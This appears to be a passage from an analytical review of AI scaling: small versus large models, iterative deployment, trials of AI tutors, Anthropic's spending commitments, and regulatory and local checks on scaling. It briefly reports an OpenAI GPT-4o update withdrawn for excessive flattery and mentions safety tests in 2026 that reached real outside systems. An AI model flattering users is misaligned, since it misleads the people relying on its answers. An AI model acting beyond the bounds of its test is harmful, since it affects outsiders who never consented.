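In *A few notes on the scalar foundations of foundation models*, Dhaliwal (2026), a media scholar at the University of Basel, argues that nothing we need from AI requires the largest models. The paper also argues that companies build very broad models partly to postpone deciding what they are for, and leave the public to find uses for them. Dhaliwal would prefer researchers and communities to choose the scale themselves. They could run models on their own machines, keep their data private, and build systems that do one task well, even if they do most others badly.

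Dhaliwal makes the doubtful supporting claim that most of AI's ecological impact comes from training models rather than running them. Varoquaux and colleagues cite Google's estimate that running models accounted for 60 per cent of its AI-related energy use. This may even strengthen the case for small models, because much of the saving would come from everyday use.

A more serious objection is that general-purpose models from the biggest developers lead on the hardest tasks, such as long programming jobs and research mathematics. Many small models also get their abilities from large ones through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it released six smaller models trained on the outputs of its large model R1. R1 would not have existed if everybody had followed Dhaliwal's advice.

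This refutes the claim that nobody needs a very large model, but it does not show that most people should use one or that every leading company must build its own. It also doesn't apply to the decision trees and logistic regressions that Varoquaux and colleagues describe, because these learned nothing from a larger model. For a hospital with a narrow question and a few thousand patients, these small methods are often the right choice.

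### Release as an experiment

A company cannot test a model in advance for uses it hasn't foreseen. OpenAI's answer is "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models and learning from what people do with them. In the 2023 OpenAI essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt and write rules, and that real use exposes faults while the stakes are lower. Developing AI in secret and then releasing something far more powerful all at once does sound worse.

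The policy has sometimes worked as intended. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering, a fault the company's own tests had not detected. By then, a great many people had used the update without knowing they were testing it.

Dhaliwal objects to the lack of consent, describing the public as beta testers "whether we want or not". Users at least accept some terms of use, but a teacher who has to rethink homework because students have a chatbot never agreed to anything, and neither did the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car. Tests that developers intend to contain can also affect outsiders. In 2026, some safety tests of AI models reached real outside systems.

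Individual consent cannot be the only way to decide on these risks, because no technology could spread if every bystander had a veto. Public bodies usually decide for everyone, as they do with new medicines. Iterative deployment resembles the scrutiny during scaling that Pfotenhauer and colleagues recommend, but the company decides what to measure, what counts as a fault and when to continue. It also lacks a control group, so it reveals sudden changes in a model much better than slow effects on how people learn or work.

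### What trials of AI tutors can show

AI tutoring has been tested in trials much like those of the poverty laboratory J-PAL, which helped to pay for one of them. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where enrolment surged after the government began paying for free schooling in 2018 and qualified teachers remain scarce. Researchers randomly assigned 24 of 48 mathematics classes to use the Gemini model in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

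Scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more. If the reported trend is a straight line, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

Google writes that the intervention is "not a technological fix" and gives the teachers much of the credit. It also obtained consent from parents and teachers and the agreement of the students. This is much more careful than the solutionism in the 2022 article. But the other classes continued with ordinary lessons, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from Gemini rather than the devices, the work in pairs and the structure of the lessons.

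*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the two-year trial that J-PAL helped to fund in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose grades in which struggling students would practise mathematics on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what would be expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research.

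Most students hardly used the tutor. The typical student messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The programme may still be worth buying, because it cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan prefers to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate is legitimate, but a school board should expect a gain nearer the lower figures, because some students will leave the programme or take little part.

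University trials have produced conflicting results even on whether AI helps or harms. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) counts a randomised trial, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), among the major studies with negative results.

Li and colleagues found the opposite in their own trial. They asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics, and randomly decided who would use them at once and who would wait a term. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations. They think the results differ because earlier studies imposed one tool on everybody. That explanation would support critics of scaling, but the trial did not test it, because no class received a centrally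 designed tool for comparison. The instructors had also volunteered, so they presumably liked the idea.

Averages don't resolve the disagreement. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the mean effect across 14 studies at 0.19 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, though it counted differences of up to a quarter of a standard deviation as equivalent. These results are good reasons to think that AI can teach, but a minister can't infer from them whether a particular tutor will help in the country's own schools, where the result may depend on the teachers, what students would otherwise be doing, and how far behind they are. For example, all the students in the Tennessee programme were struggling, and in Sierra Leone weaker students gained least.

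A programme's results can also depend on who runs it. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity managed the scheme but not when the government did. Google organised its trial with partners, trained the teachers and supplied the model. A ministry that took over Google's scheme might do some of this less well.

AI products can change during or after a trial, a difficulty J-PAL's deworming trials did not have because a pill stays the same from one year to the next. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, and Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically because so few students sought its help. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announces further trials in other countries and a guide to running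 "faster, scalable studies". Faster studies should help researchers keep up with changing models, but short trials cannot show whether the gains last. A ministry would be wise to test a tutor in its own schools before buying it for all of them, and to test it again after a major update.

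## How promises of future AI attract money and power

A ministry can test an AI tutor before paying for it, but investors in AI companies are often paying for models and data centres that do not exist yet, so they can judge only a forecast. The idea of future-oriented value fits AI developers well, although Pfotenhauer and colleagues, who proposed it, did not apply it to them.

A developer forecasts that a larger model will be able to do more, and uses this to predict what customers will pay. It uses the expected revenue to justify ordering chips, electricity and buildings now. These orders make the first forecast easier to fulfil, since the developer needs the equipment to train the larger model. They also make the plan harder to abandon, because the developer has to pay whether or not the customers arrive.

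### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had committed itself to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Whether these commitments look prudent or reckless depends mostly on the growth rate one assumes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and at that rate it would take 13 years to bring in as much as it has promised to spend. If revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it had just done, it would take two years, but by then Anthropic would have to be taking in about $370 billion a quarter.

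Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to sign multi-year compute deals. Compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more", and Anthropic mainly blamed this for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Signing long contracts is a sensible way to cut costs, and a company can do it without believing that superintelligence is coming. But once it has signed them, it must keep growing to afford them.

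The revenue is evidence that this is not all speculation, since it was 12 times what Anthropic had earned a year earlier and came from customers paying for models that already existed. Some critics did not expect this. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025), a review of the obstacles to scaling, quotes a remark that nobody knew generative AI's main uses "or how it will make money". It also cites an estimate that some of the largest technology companies needed about $600 billion of annual revenue to break even on their data centres, and were about $500 billion short. The remark now looks wrong, but the estimate may still describe a real gap, because spending has grown along with revenue.

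The cycle can also work in reverse. If investors stop believing the forecasts, developers will find it harder to raise money for the next data centre, even if the forecasts were right. That can help to delay the larger models that investors doubted would arrive.

### Two power laws

People who defend this spending often appeal to "the power law", a phrase that covers two unrelated things. Peter Thiel's power law describes how returns vary across start-ups. In a simple version, the share of companies that return more than x times the original investment is

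P(return > x) = x^(−a)

where x is at least 1 and a is a constant that sets how unequal the returns are. If a is 1, one company in ten returns more than ten times the money and one in a hundred returns more than a hundred times. A fund's results then depend heavily on whether it owns one of the rare winners.

The AI power law, by contrast, relates a model's prediction error to its training compute and does not depend on how any company fares against its rivals.

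Neither law implies the other. The AI scaling law could hold exactly in a market where every developer had a similar model and none made much money. Start-up returns were very unequal long before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model. An investor who expects a small improvement in a model to bring an enormous return also has to assume that the winner will take nearly all the customers, an assumption MacKenzie suggests the companies make.

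So far the evidence for that assumption is mixed. Anthropic's growth shows that a leading developer can win customers very quickly. But the company also told investors that price reductions and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be part of the reason. That amount is small compared with $17 billion, but a company without close rivals would have less need to lower its prices.

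### Two essays about the future

Company leaders also make grander forecasts. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten thousand words by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman promised that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". Amodei imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

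Barkett identifies four moves that both men make. They deny being prophets while making prophecies. They present artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, as the next stage of history. They admit serious risks but place them within a hopeful story. They make their own companies seem essential to a good outcome without describing them as businesses.

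Altman's and Amodei's essays are examples of what STS scholars call a sociotechnical imaginary, a vision of a desirable future that institutions promote until it seems natural. Barkett also draws on research into expectations, according to which promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Meanwhile, people stop considering other futures. If readers never think of slower development, or of development under different institutions, Altman and Amodei do not need to argue against it.

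A simpler explanation is that executives talk up the future to support their companies' valuations and keep regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this but thinks it incomplete, because the essays also help establish their writers as people entitled to speak for humanity about AI. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays were only a sales pitch, but this kind of authority is harder to regulate.

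Barkett's comparison can't show which explanation matters more, because it covers only two texts, both by heads of AI companies. Optimistic essays by cancer researchers or rocket builders might make the same four moves. Barkett acknowledges that the method also can't show whether readers believed the two texts. In 2026, Anthropic's accounts gave investors better reasons to buy its shares than anything in a two-year-old essay did.

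### Who ends up in control

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that pursuing scale was a choice that left a few of those companies in control. Microsoft, Google and Meta had invested far more in AI than traditional venture capitalists. Seven technology companies made up more than 30 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so the failure of AI would hurt the whole stock market. AI Now thinks this positions the companies to become "too big to fail", like the banks that governments rescued. The public also pays for the infrastructure through taxes and higher energy bills, and will continue to do so for years.

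*Limits to AI Growth* focuses more on who bears the other burdens of scaling. It describes scaling as a self-reinforcing loop that continues until it reaches a limit, such as a shortage of electricity, data or willing investors. Companies can often get past a limit for a while by shifting the burden onto other people. For example, during a drought in Uruguay, Google planned a data centre there that would use as much water as 55,000 people. Gig workers in countries such as India and Kenya earned $1.46 an hour for work that AI models depend on.

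The cost of entry is a strong reason to expect a few organisations to dominate AI, since few can promise $895 billion. The argument that they will keep control permanently is weaker. AI Now itself says that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models with far fewer resources. If so, scale protects the leading companies less than AI Now fears. AI Now also treats Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, as an example of companies committing further to scale after DeepSeek's success. But OpenAI announced Stargate the day after DeepSeek released R1, which left almost no time to plan a response.

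Anthropic's rise shows that a newcomer can challenge the established firms in making models, but Amazon and Google both invest in it and supply some of its compute. Making models may be an easier business to enter than owning the computing equipment, so scale could remain concentrated in a few companies even if many had good models.

### What the developers reply

Developers say the people who benefit from AI far outnumber those who own it, and falling prices support this claim. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye calculated, a small firm or a school can soon afford what only a large company could buy before. But low prices do not give these users any say in what developers build next. Cheaper AI may also strengthen the largest suppliers if it brings the "exponentially more demand" that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, expects.

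Another reply is that a developer who slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful rival. This is a serious argument, but it supports a common rule more than it supports carrying on. In September 2026, Amodei said that the industry must slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). He asked for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Slower development is therefore now part of what AI leaders say in public. A waiver would need tight limits, however, because companies allowed to agree on a slower pace could also be tempted to agree on prices or on keeping newcomers out.

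The same reasoning applies between countries. American politicians of both parties have treated AI as a national security matter, and at a congressional hearing in April 2025 some cited China's coal-powered data centres while arguing against relying on renewable energy. If China would build equally powerful systems anyway, an American pause might change who controls them more than whether they exist. That gives the United States a reason to care about its lead, but it doesn't determine how large the lead should be or whether private companies should own the systems that provide it.

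### Who can slow or refuse scaling

By the end of 2026, several institutions had or were seeking some power over scaling. They act on different kinds of scale and at different times.

| Check | Kind of scale | Stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Training and deployment | During development and before release | The company |
| EU AI Act | Training scale triggers the duties; sanctions limit deployment | Once the provider knows a model will cross the threshold, and after release | The European Commission |
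| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Training and deployment | During development and before internal or external use | The US Commerce Department |
| Local votes on data centres | Corporate | Usually before construction | Local voters |

None of these lets people outside the companies redirect AI towards other problems. They can only slow it, attach conditions or refuse it.

In a safety framework, a company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It then tests for them and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Company staff know the models best and can act before outsiders hear of a problem. But a company can rewrite its own promises. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements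 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders may soon have a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 17 times the compute used to train DeepMind's Chinchilla. Article 52, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission, the provider must also assess and reduce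 systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The 2022 article left open how large something should be before closer scrutiny begins, and the Act's compute threshold is one answer. Compute is a convenient measure because a company can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. But as methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model for closer scrutiny if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

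Crossing the threshold does not oblige anyone to stop training. The Commission's strongest power, described on its *Article 93* page, is to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Using them will be demanding for a small staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

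The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, require developers to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Inputs include compute, so officials could directly limit the scale of training. Hashim and colleagues say this is the first bill to address the pace of development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. A rival proposal, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

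A limit on inputs would be easier to check than one on capabilities, which METR's researchers say are becoming harder to measure. But developers could also get around it more easily, by finding more efficient methods. A bigger problem is that, although the Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than 20-fold in that time.

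The bill is also far from becoming law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, its three sponsors say it sets a minimum that states may exceed, and one says they are still seeking advice on the text. Only one of the sponsors is a Republican.

Companies are also trying to shape such laws. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies". Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and would arguably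 make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it also requires officials to predict a disaster with some precision before they can act.

Local voters have been much more willing to refuse. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They favoured limits in all but one (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). The results included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, though nine of the 40 votes for limits were non-binding. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, chose to require their approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

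These votes are a poor guide to what people think of larger AI models. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise, which a town might also have about a factory. Data centres can also bring jobs and property tax. A company that one town turns away can build in another, but if many towns refuse, sites could become harder to find. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71 per cent of people in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

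Voters in Perry, another Ohio community, chose financial guarantees instead of a ban. Developers of the largest data centres must now provide these guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. A company that seeks the incentives by promising future benefits therefore has to back that promise with some of its own money.
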